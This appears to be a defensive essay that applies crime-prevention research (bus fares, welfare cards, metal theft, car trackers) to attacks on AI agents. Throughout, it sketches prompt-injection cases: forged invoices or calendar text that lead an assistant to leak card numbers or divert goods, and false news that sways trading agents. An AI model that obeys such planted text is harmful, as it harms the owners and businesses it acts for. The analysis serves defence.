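The *V* in the formula is an average, so a few very valuable victims can make an attack profitable even when most agents are worth little. Suppose limits hold the attacker's gain to $1 per victim for all but ten of the 100,000 agents, and each of those ten can release $1 million. With *p* at 1%, the ten add $100,000 to the attacker's expected takings, which turns the campaign's expected loss of $1,100 into an expected profit of about $98,900. About nine campaigns in ten would still lose money because none of the ten would fall for the text, but an attacker who can afford to keep trying would accept those odds.

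Hardening leaves a similar gap if some agents remain weakly defended. If attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time against nine-tenths of the agents and 5% of the time against the rest, the average success rate would be 0.59%. At $50 a success, the attacker would make $27,400, most of it from the weakly defended tenth.

An attacker who knows which agents are valuable can also target only those. If a successful attack on one agent would yield $1 million and has a 1% chance of working, the attacker can justify spending up to $10,000 on an attempt, enough to study the company and practise on a copy of its agent. Limits on how much an agent can transfer would help most here, but they may be hard to apply because an agent that pays a large firm's suppliers has to be able to move large sums. The firm also needs to make the agent harder to fool, and probably needs a person to approve the biggest payments.

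For attackers who don't want money, *V* is whatever success is worth to them, so a lower card limit doesn't reduce it for the former employee who wants to insult customers. The owner could reduce *V* by approving each message before it is sent, but that would make the assistant much less useful. Hardening lowers *p* for this attacker even if nobody foresaw the motive, and it is the better defence in such cases.

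### What a fooled trading agent earns the attacker

*Fake News, Real Crashes*, a study of share-trading agents, gives figures for several parts of the formula. Its attacker can only post text where the agents look for news. Planted instructions changed the agent's decision 14% of the time, while false news changed it 62% of the time. Two short false reports, one that a chief executive had been arrested and one that a finance chief had admitted inflating revenue, worked on all 15 shares in every trial.

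Defences against planted instructions are poorly suited to false news, which contains no instruction to detect or rank. If a forged trade bulletin announced that oak prices would double on Monday, the workshop's assistant might rush to buy oak even if it refuses every order from a stranger.

More capable models only partly solved the problem. The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, but the more advanced GPT-5 still changed its decision in 45% of trials of five strong attacks. Rearranging the agents helped far more. When three analyst agents reported to another agent, which compared their assessments before a trader acted, the attack success rate fell from 75% to 9%. Rearranging the agents also lowers *p*, so the study does not show that defenders cannot control *p*.

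Despite these success rates, the attacker earns little. A false report costs under a cent to write and brings in about $10 for every $16,000 of orders it triggers. The $16,000 comes from a simulation on past share prices and is roughly 80% of the $20,000 that each agent can spend. The $10 is an estimate for thinly traded shares and assumes that the attacker has money and a brokerage account. It would probably be lower for the larger companies in the simulation.

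An attacker who gains $10 per fooled agent and succeeds 62% of the time makes an average of $6.20 for each agent that reads the item. If preparation cost $2,000, as in the invented campaign, the attacker would need about 320 readers to break even. The study does not estimate how many agents read the same news, so it does not show whether the fraud would be profitable.

The study shows that an attacker's gain can be far smaller than the victim's exposure, since the agent's orders were worth $16,000, about 1,600 times the attacker's $10 profit. The orders are not losses, because the owner holds shares in return. But daily false good news increased an account's largest fall from its peak by up to 17 percentage points, and a saboteur who wanted to expose investors to that risk would not care about the $10. The study suggests limiting how much any one decision can change an agent's holdings. If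 each order could use no more than a tenth of the agent's $20,000, the $16,000 would shrink to $2,000 even when the agent believed the false report. That would reduce the reward for both the fraudster and the saboteur.

### When the attacker goes elsewhere

The formula so far compares attacking agents with doing nothing, but most attackers have other options. Let *B* be the profit from the next-best use of the same time and money, such as deceiving people directly. An attacker who wants only money keeps attacking agents as long as

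*N* × *p* × *V* − *F* − *N* × *c* > *B*

Suppose the attacker's other option, *B*, earns $5,000. The undefended campaign earns $47,900, so the attacker stays. A tenfold cut in *V* reduces that to $2,900, which is still a profit but less than *B*, so the attacker switches to the other option. This is displacement. A tenfold cut in *p* would have the same effect, so hardening can displace crime just as payoff reduction can. If *B* were zero or less, the attacker would stay for the $2,900 and stop only when the campaign began to lose money, which would be discouragement rather than displacement.

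When attackers have a better alternative, a smaller cut in the payoff is enough to drive them away from agents. With *B* at $5,000 and *p* at 1%, the attacker leaves once *V* falls below $7.10, while with no alternative *V* has to fall below $2.10. If the attackers go back to deceiving people, which Proofpoint thinks still works very well, protecting agents shifts the harm to those people.

Attackers who have already paid their fixed costs are harder to deter. With *V* at $1, a newcomer would lose $1,100, but someone who bought the tools last month has already spent the $2,000 and would make $900 from the next campaign. That attacker will continue until the tools stop working or another activity would earn more than $900 after its own start-up costs. Limiting the payoff might therefore deter new attackers some time before existing ones quit, although the delay would be shorter if the tools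 were sold by monthly subscription.

The thieves' next-best option may involve the same agent. Suppose stolen cards become worthless to them, but one assistant in 200 can be tricked into diverting goods worth $30 to them. Across 100,000 agents, that brings in $15,000, for a profit of $12,900. The thieves would keep emailing the same inboxes and change only what the planted paragraph asks for.

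## Does taking away the reward reduce crime?

The formulas so far assume that people attack less when the reward is smaller. Researchers have tested this on robbers, burglars and thieves, all of whom had to be near what they stole, so the results are only indirect evidence about people who attack AI agents.

### Exact fares on New York buses

American bus drivers in the 1960s carried cash so they could give change. Robberies of drivers and assaults on them rose fivefold between 1963 and 1968, according to *Robbery and Assault of Bus Drivers*, which examined exact fares, alarms and photography as remedies. In May 1968 a robber in Washington, D.C. shot one driver, and someone murdered another eight days later. Washington soon stopped its drivers from giving change. New York followed in August 1969 by requiring exact fares, so its drivers no longer needed to carry money.

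*The Impact of Police Activity on Crime* (Chaiken, Lawless and Stevenson, 1974) found that reported bus robberies in New York rose from almost none in early 1968 to 67 a month just before buses began requiring exact fares. Afterwards no month had more than 7. A separate study of 15 cities with exact fares found that monthly bus robberies fell by 98% on average. Cities tend to act when a crime is at its worst, so some of the fall might have happened anyway, and the 15-city study covered only a few months before and after the change. But neither limitation could easily account for a fall of 98%.

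It is harder to tell whether the robbers gave up or went elsewhere. Subway robberies grew by 46% a year before exact fares and by 92% a year afterward. A transit policeman told *The New York Times* that the people who used to hold up buses and taxis were now robbing the subway's change booths.

Chaiken and colleagues thought that robbers had moved from the subway to buses and then back. They fitted a growth curve to subway robberies from spring 1965 to mid-1968 and from early 1970 to mid-1971, leaving out the wave of bus robberies in between. The curve rose by about 56% a year. In every quarter when robbers held up buses more than once every three days, subway robberies were below the curve, which suggests that some subway robbers had switched to buses. Bus and subway robberies together were above the curve, so the buses had apparently also attracted robberies that would not otherwise have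 happened. After buses began requiring exact fares, subway robberies returned to the curve but did not rise above it. On this reading, the former subway robbers went back to the subway, but the extra bus robberies were not replaced by subway robberies.

This inference depends heavily on the curve. Chaiken and colleagues could not explain why robberies grew so steadily. At 56% a year, robberies would nearly double in 18 months, so a modest error in the growth rate would noticeably change the number of subway robberies that seem to be missing in 1969. The curve also begins just after the city sent many more police into the subway and robberies dropped, so some of the later growth may have been a recovery from that low point. But the curve hardly changed when the researchers fitted it only to the years before 1968, so the return to the expected level was not just a result of including the later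 data. The movement in both directions is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

The extra robbers may also have moved to targets that nobody was watching. Taxi robberies rose in the three months after exact fares began, though Chaiken and colleagues call the evidence that robbers moved to taxis marginal at best. They also cite Richard Danzig's argument that an administrator responsible for buses, taxis and subways together might never have agreed to exact fares. The change helped the bus company but may have harmed others. Even so, exact fares clearly protected bus drivers.

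### Welfare payments without cash

Exact fares took cash away from a single target, whereas Missouri reduced the cash in whole neighbourhoods when it stopped paying welfare by cheque. Many recipients had no bank account and cashed a month's money all at once, which made them attractive to robbers. Between June 1997 and May 1998, the state replaced the cheques with a type of debit card, county by county, in eight phases. It did this to reduce fraud and stigma, so the date each county switched probably had little to do with its crime rate.

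*Less Cash, Less Crime* (Wright, Tekin and colleagues, 2014) compared counties that already had the cards with counties still waiting for them. It used monthly police figures and allowed for lasting differences between counties, statewide changes, and each county's long-term trend. Crime fell by 9.8%, or about 30 recorded crimes a month in a county of average size. The published version (2017) added counties in the states bordering Missouri and found a 9.2% fall.

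| Crime (2014 working paper) | Estimated change | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assault | −12.5% | Strong |
| Larceny (theft without force or a break-in) | −9.6% | Fairly strong |
| Burglary | −7.9% | Weaker |
| Robbery | +2.8% | Could easily be chance |
| Car theft | +2.8% | Could easily be chance |
| Rape | −17% | Could easily be chance |

The table includes rape as a check. If the police in each county had happened to increase their patrols in the month the cards arrived, many kinds of crime might have fallen, and the drop could have been wrongly attributed to the cards. Offenders rarely commit rape to get cash, so a clear drop in rape at the same time would have pointed to a cause other than the cards.

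Wright and colleagues report no effect on rape, but only because the estimate is so imprecise. The estimated fall is larger than for any other crime in the table, and a rough calculation from the published figures gives a plausible range from a fall of nearly half to a rise of about 14%. This check therefore can't rule out a fall in rape as large as the fall in theft. A second check is more reassuring because arrests for offences other than drug crimes fell by about 9%, whereas extra patrols would probably have raised them.

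The result for robbery is awkward because robbery is the most direct way to take cash from someone. Wright and colleagues point out that most Missouri counties had few or no robberies, which left little to measure. When they compared only Kansas City's county and the city of St Louis with the rest of the state, robbery appeared to fall, but in their strictest test the fall could still have been due to chance. They suggest that assault fell because offenders had less to spend on drink and drugs and fewer thefts to avenge, which is possible, but they did not test it.

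Thieves do not seem to have moved to counties that still paid by cheque, since crime did not clearly rise where a neighbouring county had switched. However, when Wright and colleagues excluded counties along the boundary between the two systems, which removed more than half of their data, the overall fall in crime shrank to 4.6% and could have been due to chance.

The cards also left some cash in circulation, because recipients could still withdraw money from machines. Wright and colleagues calculated that at most $55.9 million a month could have left the streets. If their estimate is right, crime fell even though the cards only reduced the reward.

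### How closely theft follows price

Changes in market prices show more directly what a partial cut in the reward does, because they change what a thief can get for the same object. *The Changing Returns to Crime* (Draca, Koutmeridis and Machin, 2019) matched London police records of stolen items with monthly prices for 44 kinds of consumer goods from 2002 to 2012. It estimated that thefts of a good would fall by about 3.5% if its price fell by 10% relative to other goods, an elasticity of about 0.35.

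Thieves responded much more strongly to the price of metal. Draca and colleagues estimated an elasticity of about 1.5 for metals overall and 1.8 for copper. They based these figures on price changes that began in world markets, for example when China's growing economy needed more copper. This matters because a local fashion for a product can raise its price and also give thieves more of it to steal, whereas world demand for copper raises the price without putting more cable beside London's railways.

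If the elasticity *e* stays the same however large the price change,

thefts after ÷ thefts before = (reward after ÷ reward before)^*e*

The formula gives these falls in theft:

| Cut in the reward | Consumer goods (*e* = 0.35) | Metals (*e* = 1.5) | Copper (*e* = 1.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 15% | 17% |
| 50% | 22% | 65% | 71% |
| 90% | 55% | 97% | 98% |

The bottom row goes far beyond most of the price changes that Draca and colleagues observed, so it is only an illustration. Halving the reward might prevent a fifth of thefts or two-thirds of them, depending on the elasticity. Metal may be at the high end because thieves steal it only to sell it, whereas someone who steals a bicycle can also ride it. An attacker who wants card numbers to sell is more like the metal thief, but nobody has measured an elasticity for attacks on agents.

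An elasticity can also overstate how much society gains from a price cut. Draca and colleagues compared goods with one another, and thieves who lose interest in audio players may steal phones instead. The 0.35 therefore includes some displacement and doesn't show how far crime as a whole would fall. Draca and colleagues still attribute 10% to 15% of the 35% drop in London's property theft over the decade to changing prices.

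Attacks on agents may also respond less smoothly than thefts to a falling payoff. A metal thief can go out on fewer nights when copper prices are low, but an attacker whose extra emails cost almost nothing has little reason to send fewer. A modest cut in the payoff might therefore have no effect on a particular attacker unless it made the attacks unprofitable. The total number of attacks could still decline gradually, because different attackers might quit at different payoff levels.

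### Making stolen metal harder to sell

When metal prices rose between 2009 and 2011, thieves in England and Wales stripped cable from railways and lead from church roofs. The authorities responded by making stolen metal harder to sell. From January 2012, scrap dealers who joined Operation Tornado, a voluntary police scheme, asked for identification at every cash sale and kept a copy for a year. Over 80% of dealers joined. Parliament banned cash payments for scrap that December, and the Scrap Metal Dealers Act 2013 added stricter licensing.

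Metal prices had passed their peak by then, so thefts might have fallen without the measures. Morgan, Hoare and Byron (2015), in *An evaluation of government/law enforcement interventions aimed at reducing metal theft*, tried to separate the two causes. They used thefts reported by energy and telecoms networks, which are only about 6% of all metal thefts but among the most costly. These fell by about half, from an average of 47 per region per month before the measures to 24 afterwards. After allowing for copper prices and the general decline in theft, they attributed a fall of about 30% to the measures. They could not tell how much of that 30% came from the identity checks, the cash ban or the new Act.

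The timing of the scheme provides a better test, because police forces joined Operation Tornado at different times in 2012 while the price of copper was much the same everywhere. *Prices, Policing and Policy* (Kirchmaier, Machin and colleagues, 2018) compares the 33 forces that joined by June with the 10 that waited until September. Metal thefts from the railways had followed similar trends in the two groups until the end of 2011. During the first eight months of 2012, thefts fell by about 35% in the early areas relative to the late ones. A fall in the national price can't explain why thefts dropped first where dealers had started checking identities.

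The metal recyclers' trade body, BMRA, gives more weight to prices, noting that scrap lost 57% of its value on average between 2012 and 2016 and that this matched the fall in thefts. Falling prices may well explain much of the later decline in thefts, but they don't undermine the comparison between early and late areas in 2012. The evidence that the 2013 Act reduced theft is weaker. Kirchmaier and colleagues found that the Act reduced scrap dealers' turnover by about 17%, but they did not test its effect on theft. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2022), which reviewed the government's assessment of the Act, accepted that it had probably achieved its aim but wanted more robust evaluations in future.

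Evidence from other places provides some support. Morgan and colleagues describe a study in St Louis, where metal thefts halved after the city limited anonymous cash sales, while burglary fell by only 15%. Scotland had no such controls, and thefts from its energy networks rose in 2013. Thieves may have crossed the border, but there was no such rise in Scottish railway thefts, so Morgan and colleagues call the evidence of displacement tentative.

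Recorded metal theft in England and Wales had fallen to a record low by early 2025, according to Barnet Post's *Significantly fewer metal thefts recorded in London* (2025). But thieves still pay attention to prices. According to a metal seller's analysis of police data, described in SpecFinish's *Copper thefts are soaring in the UK*, total metal theft fell between 2023 and 2025, but copper's share of it grew from 13% to 20% as copper became more expensive.

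Criminologists class market disruption as a way of reducing rewards, but the identity checks made it easier for the police to find the seller without changing what a dealer would pay for copper. Some of the 35% may therefore reflect a greater fear of arrest, which would do less to deter an attacker who sells stolen passwords anonymously from another country.

### Property marking

Property marking should also make stolen goods harder to sell, but its record is much weaker. Owners engrave their valuables or paint them with an invisible liquid that police can trace to one household, and they usually advertise that they have done so. The Danish Ministry of Justice's *Burglary prevention* (2018) describes a trial in Aarhus where residents put stickers on their front doors and mailboxes to warn burglars.

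Knutsson (1984), in *Operation Identification*, followed an area of about 3,500 houses outside Stockholm for four years and found that burglar alarms reduced a house's risk of burglary but marking property did not. An alarm makes the burglary itself riskier, whereas a marked television works as well as any other, and the mark matters only if a buyer or a police officer looks for it. Laycock (1985), writing for the British government, noted that marking appealed to common sense but that hardly anyone in the United Kingdom had tried to gather firm evidence of its effect on burglary.

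A more recent trial had much more promising early results. In 2018, police gave out 345 property-marking kits in a neighbourhood of West Bromwich, in the English Midlands. *A quasi-experimental evaluation of the impact of forensic property marking* (Chainey, 2022) reports that burglary fell by 82% compared with three control areas during the first six months. But *Micro Places*, a summary of the trial by the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy, classes the trial's effects as mixed and its methods as moderately rigorous.

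The police had chosen the neighbourhood because it had a lot of burglary, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Officers had also visited residents to tell them about the scheme, and burglars may have noticed them. Criminal damage fell too. Vandals don't profit from resale, so the police visits, or a belief that the area had become risky, would explain that fall better than a lower resale price.

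### What thieves know about the reward

These measures differed in how much of the reward they removed. Exact fares left a robber with almost nothing to take from a driver, and bus robbery nearly stopped. Welfare cards and scrap controls left some reward in place and had smaller effects, with reductions of roughly a tenth and a third respectively. Marked goods are often still valuable to the thief. The amount of reward removed may explain the different results, but this is only a reasonable guess because it rests on a handful of very different cases.

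The measures also differed in how easily thieves could discover them. Anyone who boarded a New York bus could see that the driver no longer gave change. Scrapyards in Operation Tornado put up posters about the identity checks, so a thief would learn of them by the time he tried to sell his first load. After the switch to welfare cards, thieves could find out for themselves that people were carrying less cash. A burglar can't see an invisible mark on a television, so he has to learn about it from the sticker on the door, and even then he has to believe that the mark will make the television harder to sell.

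The New York subway offers separate evidence that offenders act on what they believe. In April 1965, the city sent extra police into the subway, but only between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Serious crime fell during the day as well, although daytime policing had not changed. The daytime drop lasted about eight months. Chaiken and colleagues call it a phantom effect and suggest that offenders had heard about the extra police but not about their hours. This case is about the risk of arrest, but false beliefs about rewards could work in the same way. Robbers will keep attacking an empty target if they think it is full, and may leave a full one alone for a while if they think it is empty.

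Offenders can learn about rewards faster than that. Draca and colleagues found that most of the response to a price change came within three months, presumably because thieves sell what they steal and soon notice when it brings in less. Attackers who profit from agents would get similar feedback if a campaign stopped making money, but they might not know why it stopped. An attacker whose forged invoice earns nothing can't tell whether the assistant ignored the planted paragraph, a filter removed the email, or the assistant obeyed but had no password to give. The attacker might then write a more persuasive email, which would still fail against an assistant with no password but could harm businesses whose assistants do have one.

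If the comparison with street crime holds, a limit should deter more attackers when a developer builds it into every copy of a popular assistant and announces it than when a single workshop adopts it. Attackers could read about the developer's limit or confirm it on their own copy, much as robbers could see that bus drivers had no change.

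## When one target is protected, does crime move or do others benefit?

The workshop's precautions could push crime to the joinery down the road, which criminologists call displacement, or reduce crime there too, which they call diffusion of benefits. They have looked for both effects for decades, mostly in streets, car parks and housing estates.

### Five ways for crime to move

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* lists five things offenders can change in response to a preventive measure. The examples here are invented.

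| What changes | A burglar might | The workshop's thief might |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Work on the next estate | Send the forged invoice to the joinery |
| Time | Wait until the patrol goes home | Send it during a holiday, when nobody checks what the assistant did |
| Target | Break into shops instead of homes | Deceive the owner instead of the assistant |
| Method | Come in through the front because a gate blocks the back | Hide the text in a calendar invitation |
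| Type of offence | Take up shoplifting | Have the assistant divert timber instead of sending card numbers |

Distance matters little to an attacker who sends emails, because the joinery's inbox is as easy to reach as the workshop's. This limits how well the research applies to agents, since criminologists know much more about crime moving between places than about the other four kinds of displacement.

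Displacement can still leave people better off. If a measure prevents 100 crimes and 50 new ones appear nearby, there are 50 fewer crimes. The new crimes may also be less serious, or the victims less vulnerable. Criminologists call this benign displacement. Malign displacement leaves victims or society worse off. For example, thieves who can no longer collect £50 card payments might start diverting £400 loads of oak and succeed just as often.

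### When moving is worth the trouble

Rational choice theory predicts that offenders blocked from one crime should switch to another only if it offers roughly the same benefits without a disproportionate increase in risk or effort, as Clarke and Weisburd explain in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994). This alternative is the *B* in the attacker's calculation. Many criminologists used to assume that blocked crime would always reappear somewhere, because they thought the amount of crime depended on how many people were inclined to offend.

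When Germany required motorcyclists to wear helmets, motorcycle theft fell, presumably because a thief riding without one stood out. Thieves did not shift substantially to cars or bicycles. Clarke and Weisburd suggest that neither offered the thrill of a motorcycle, and that cars may have been harder to steal and bicycles less useful for getting around.

The criminologist Nick Tilley argues that if everyone removed their locks and alarms, crime would surely rise, so locks and alarms must be preventing some crime now and not just moving it. This shows that displacement can't always be total, but the workshop's owner can't use it to predict how a card limit will affect the joinery.

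In interviews Bennett and Wright published in 1984, 43% of burglars said they would look for another opportunity if something stopped them from committing a burglary, but some took a failed attempt as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. An attacker whose next attempt costs a tenth of a cent has less reason to give up.

### What the reviews counted

In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. A single evaluation might include checks for displacement to two neighbouring areas and three other kinds of crime, so they counted each check as a separate examination. They found signs of displacement in 26% of examinations and signs of diffusion of benefits in 27%. The counts for each type come from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, and the row for all types except place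 is calculated from them.

| What might have changed | Examinations | Signs of displacement | Signs of diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All except place | 300 | 84 (28%) | 52 (17%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

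Overall, displacement and diffusion were about equally common, but the balance differed by type. Researchers who looked at other places found diffusion more often than displacement. In the 300 examinations that looked for changes in offence, target, method or time, they found displacement in 84 and diffusion in 52. These examinations are the better guide to AI agents, which have no surrounding streets for the benefits to spread into, and they make the outlook for agents less encouraging than the overall figures do.

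These percentages are shares of examinations, not of crimes that moved, so an examination in which 5 of 100 prevented burglaries reappeared next door counts the same as one in which 90 did. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and many of the studies were too weakly designed to establish either. Researchers may also have checked for some types mainly where they already suspected them. They looked for changes in timing only 31 times, so the 36% for that row could be misleadingly high.

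Only 13 of the studies had enough data for Guerette and Bowers to compare the crime displaced with the crime prevented, using a ratio called the weighted displacement quotient. When displacement occurred, it was smaller on average than the amount of crime prevented. But the comparison covered only movement between places, so it can't show whether the same is true when offenders change their methods or targets.

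### Larger and later studies

Earlier reviews had also found that displacement was usually limited. Eck reported in 1993 that 30 of 33 studies showed little or none. In 1994, Hesseling reviewed 55 studies and found no displacement in 40% of them, so most did report some. A 2012 update of Guerette and Bowers' review, which measured the size of the effects instead of only counting them, again found that benefits were about as likely as crime to spread to nearby places. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) reviewed 43 studies of areas larger than the usual crime hot spots and found that displacement was not common there either.

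A more recent review, *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, covers studies published up to March 2021. It reports some displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that looked for it, or 55%, about twice the proportion in Guerette and Bowers' review. Much of the gap may come from how the two reviews counted. If a study checks six neighbouring areas and crime rises in one, CREST counts displacement in one study out of one, while Guerette and Bowers would count it in one examination out of six.

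CREST also reports diffusion in 30 of the 33 studies that looked for it, and concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement. But fewer than half as many studies looked for diffusion as for displacement, and some researchers may have looked for it because they had already noticed crime falling nearby. *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), a briefing from the European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN), similarly concludes that displacement often has less impact than diffusion or offenders giving up.

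CREST found very few studies that reported anything other than movement between places. In one, burglars turned to businesses after residents marked their property. In another, after the port of Rotterdam tightened its security, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking, for example by bypassing checks or handing over access cards. This fairly closely parallels borrowed authority, because the traffickers relied on people who already had permission to be there, but it is a single case.

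The strongest challenge to the optimistic view comes from Bogotá. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) point out in *Place-based interventions at scale* that the median study of extra policing at crime hot spots had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, which makes small effects on the surrounding streets hard to detect. Their trial with the city covered 1,919 streets. For eight months, randomly chosen streets received nearly double the usual police patrol time, better services such as lighting, or both, while the rest received neither.

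Property crime seemed to move to nearby streets, while violent crime did not. Blattman and colleagues estimate that the city had about 990 more property crimes and 177 fewer violent crimes than it otherwise would have. These totals are imprecise, and the true effect on total crime could have been zero, but the difference between property and violent crime was statistically significant. One explanation is that people who steal for money still want money when a street becomes too risky, whereas someone who would have attacked in anger may calm down before reaching the next street.

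Patrols make crime riskier for offenders but don't change the reward, so the trial did not test payoff reduction. It does suggest that studies combining all types of crime may underestimate how readily people who offend for money will move elsewhere. Many people who might attack the workshop's assistant also want money.

### How protection can spread

Clarke and Weisburd describe two ways in which a measure can protect people who don't have it. One is deterrence, in which offenders overestimate how likely they are to be caught. A bus company in the north of England put working cameras on 2 of its 80 double-deckers and dummies on another 3. Vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. The company had shown one of the camera buses at local schools, and the children seemed to think most buses had cameras, or at least to be unsure which ones did.

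The other is discouragement, which can spread even when the risk of arrest has not changed. When London post offices put up screens to stop robberies over the counter, robberies of staff and customers who weren't behind the screens also fell. Robbers had apparently heard that post offices were harder to rob but hadn't found out exactly what had changed.

Payoff reduction would have to protect other people mainly through discouragement, since a £50 card limit doesn't help the police find the thief. The evidence for discouragement is thinner because most of the cases were found by accident. According to Clarke and Weisburd, no researchers had set out to measure either kind of diffusion as of 1994.

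### Coin meters on the Kirkholt estate

The best-known example of discouragement involved removing cash from homes. Kirkholt was an estate of 2,280 homes in Rochdale, near Manchester, where many households paid for gas and electricity through coin meters. *The Kirkholt Burglary Prevention Project, Rochdale* (Forrester, Chatterton and Pease, 1988) reports that money from the meters was among the things burglars took most often. In early 1985, burglaries on the estate were running at about 25 a year per 100 homes.

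The project replaced coin meters with ordinary billed meters. According to Clarke and Weisburd, it did this only in homes that had already been burgled, yet burglary fell across the estate. Their explanation is that when most homes had a meter full of coins, burglars could break in almost anywhere and expect to find cash. Once some meters had gone, burglars could no longer count on finding cash without a lot of extra effort. Forrester and colleagues saw no sign that burglary had moved to nearby areas or that offenders had switched to other crimes.

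Removing the meters may not explain all of the fall in burglary. The project also improved locks, marked property and organised neighbours to watch over homes after a burglary, and nobody can separate the effects. It is also unclear how many homes kept their meters. UK Parliament's *Kirkholt Project, Rochdale* records a minister's statement that the programme removed them "wherever possible". If it removed most of them, direct protection accounts for more of the fall and diffusion for less.

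Kirkholt is still a closer comparison for payoff reduction than the camera buses, because the explanation depends on what burglars expected to find. Suppose every meter holds £40 and a burglar won't break in unless he expects to find at least £30 on average. Removing just over a quarter of the meters at random would then protect every home on the estate, as long as the burglar can't tell which homes still have one.

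An attacker who sends emails would be much harder to discourage. The hypothetical campaign against 100,000 agents earned $50 from each success and broke even when the average success earned $2.10. If some agents still yield $50 and the others yield nothing, about 96% of them must yield nothing before the attacker loses money. Even an attacker who could earn $5,000 elsewhere would stay until about 86% yielded nothing. These numbers are invented, but in general, when each attempt costs little, an attacker can profit even if most targets yield nothing, so far more people have to take precautions before anyone else benefits.

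### Nuisance calls in New Jersey

Nuisance callers are more like people who attack AI agents, since they can reach thousands of people from home and each extra call costs little. In the late 1980s, New Jersey's telephone company introduced Caller-ID, a device that displays the caller's number. Clarke and Weisburd report that annoying calls fell by about 20% even though only 1% to 2% of customers had the device. Callers usually couldn't tell who had one, so they may have become wary of calling anyone.

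The original study, *Deterring Obscene Phone Callers* (Clarke, 1990), drew a more cautious conclusion. It compared 57 telephone areas that had the new technology with 155 that did not. The number of cases handled by the company's nuisance-call bureau fell by at least 25% in the areas with the technology and by about 4% in the others. Clarke warned that the larger fall might not mean fewer nuisance calls, because customers who could now identify a caller had less need to ask the bureau for help. Only a survey of customers could have shown whether the calls had decreased.

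The result is also less surprising than the 1% to 2% figure makes it look, because the same areas received a second service, Call Trace, which let any customer record the last caller's number for the authorities for $1. Customers used it 23,728 times in October 1989 alone. Callers therefore ran some risk whichever number they dialled, and part of the fall may have been direct protection.

The evidence on displacement is mixed too. Cases did not rise in the areas without the technology, which suggests that callers did not switch to dialling those areas. But in an earlier trial in a single county, requests for the bureau's tracing equipment fell by a third in that county and rose by more than half in the rest of the state. Clarke thought some callers might have switched to dialling people outside the county.

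If Caller-ID did reduce calls, it probably worked by threatening the callers' anonymity. An attacker who hits a spending limit stays anonymous, so the case supports tracing attackers more than it supports reducing what they gain.

### Hidden and advertised car trackers

LoJack, a radio transmitter hidden in a car, gives clearer evidence of when protection spreads, because companies sold it in two ways. When an owner reports a theft, someone activates the transmitter remotely and the police follow its signal. In the United States, nothing on the outside of a car showed whether it had one. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) studied the effect on car theft there. In Mexico, Ford fitted the transmitters free to certain new models in four states and advertised which models had them. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto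 Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' records to study how thieves responded.

| | United States | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Could thieves tell which cars had a tracker? | No | Largely, from the model and the state |
| What happened to theft where trackers were available? | All cars: down 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles | Cars with trackers: down 48%, or about 119 thefts a year |
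| Did thefts rise elsewhere? | Fell more modestly in the rest of the state | Same models in states without trackers: up 52%, or about 22 thefts a year |

The American city figures come from NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of the research. They show the total fall in car theft since the trackers arrived, so other changes may have contributed. Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three trackers installed in a central city prevented about one theft a year. At that rate, a city with 100,000 cars would have about 670 fewer thefts a year if 2% of them had trackers. Most of the benefit went to people without a tracker, and less than a tenth went to the tracker's owner or insurer.

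In Mexico, the 22 extra thefts equal 18% of the 119 prevented. Thieves seem to have wanted parts for particular models, so when a model became risky to steal in one state, they stole it in another. Thefts of these models rose by 156% in the nearest states but did not clearly rise farther away. Rational choice theory would predict this, since the same model across the state border was worth just as much and had no tracker.

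The 18% covers only the displacement that Gonzalez-Navarro could detect. For other models in the states without trackers, the best estimate was 42 extra thefts a year, but a rough range based on the published margin of error runs from about 50 fewer to 140 more. A figure near the top of that range would cancel the whole gain. For other models in the states with trackers, the range runs from about 760 fewer thefts to 160 more, so there may also have been a large benefit that the study couldn't confirm.

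The Mexican scheme also became partly hidden as the cars aged. After the first year, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the service. Only 60% did, and thieves could not see which ones. Thefts were down by 51% in the first year and by 44% in the second, so owners who stopped paying apparently kept much of the protection. Thieves may also not have known that the service could lapse.

Thieves can avoid cars with visible protection, but the other cars remain as attractive as before and may be stolen more often if a thief has orders to fill. When the protection is hidden, stealing any car is risky. A thief who steals 50 cars in a city where 2% have hidden trackers has about a 64% chance of taking at least one with a tracker. That car can lead the police to the thief and to the garage where the thief's associates take stolen cars apart. In Los Angeles, trackers helped the police break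 up 53 such garages.

Hiding a payoff limit would not have the same effect, because an attacker who targets an agent with nothing to steal wastes only an email. If 2% of agents held nothing of value and attackers couldn't tell which, a campaign would take in just 2% less. A fake password that alerts the supplier when someone tries it would be closer to the tracker, but it would worry only attackers the police could reach.

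The Mexican result also complicates the case for announcing limits, because attackers who can tell products apart may then concentrate on a rival's assistant that has none. This is an inference from car theft, where the thief could recognise the model at a glance. An attacker who sends the same email to everyone wouldn't be choosing between assistants.

### Who is likely to move

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing names three things that make displacement more likely, the first of which is strong motivation. Career criminals and people who steal to pay for drugs are more likely to look for another crime, while opportunists are more likely to stop. People who offend for money tend to look for crimes that pay about as well, as Mexican car thieves seem to have done. People who act out of emotion are less likely to move once the situation has changed, which fits the results from Bogotá.

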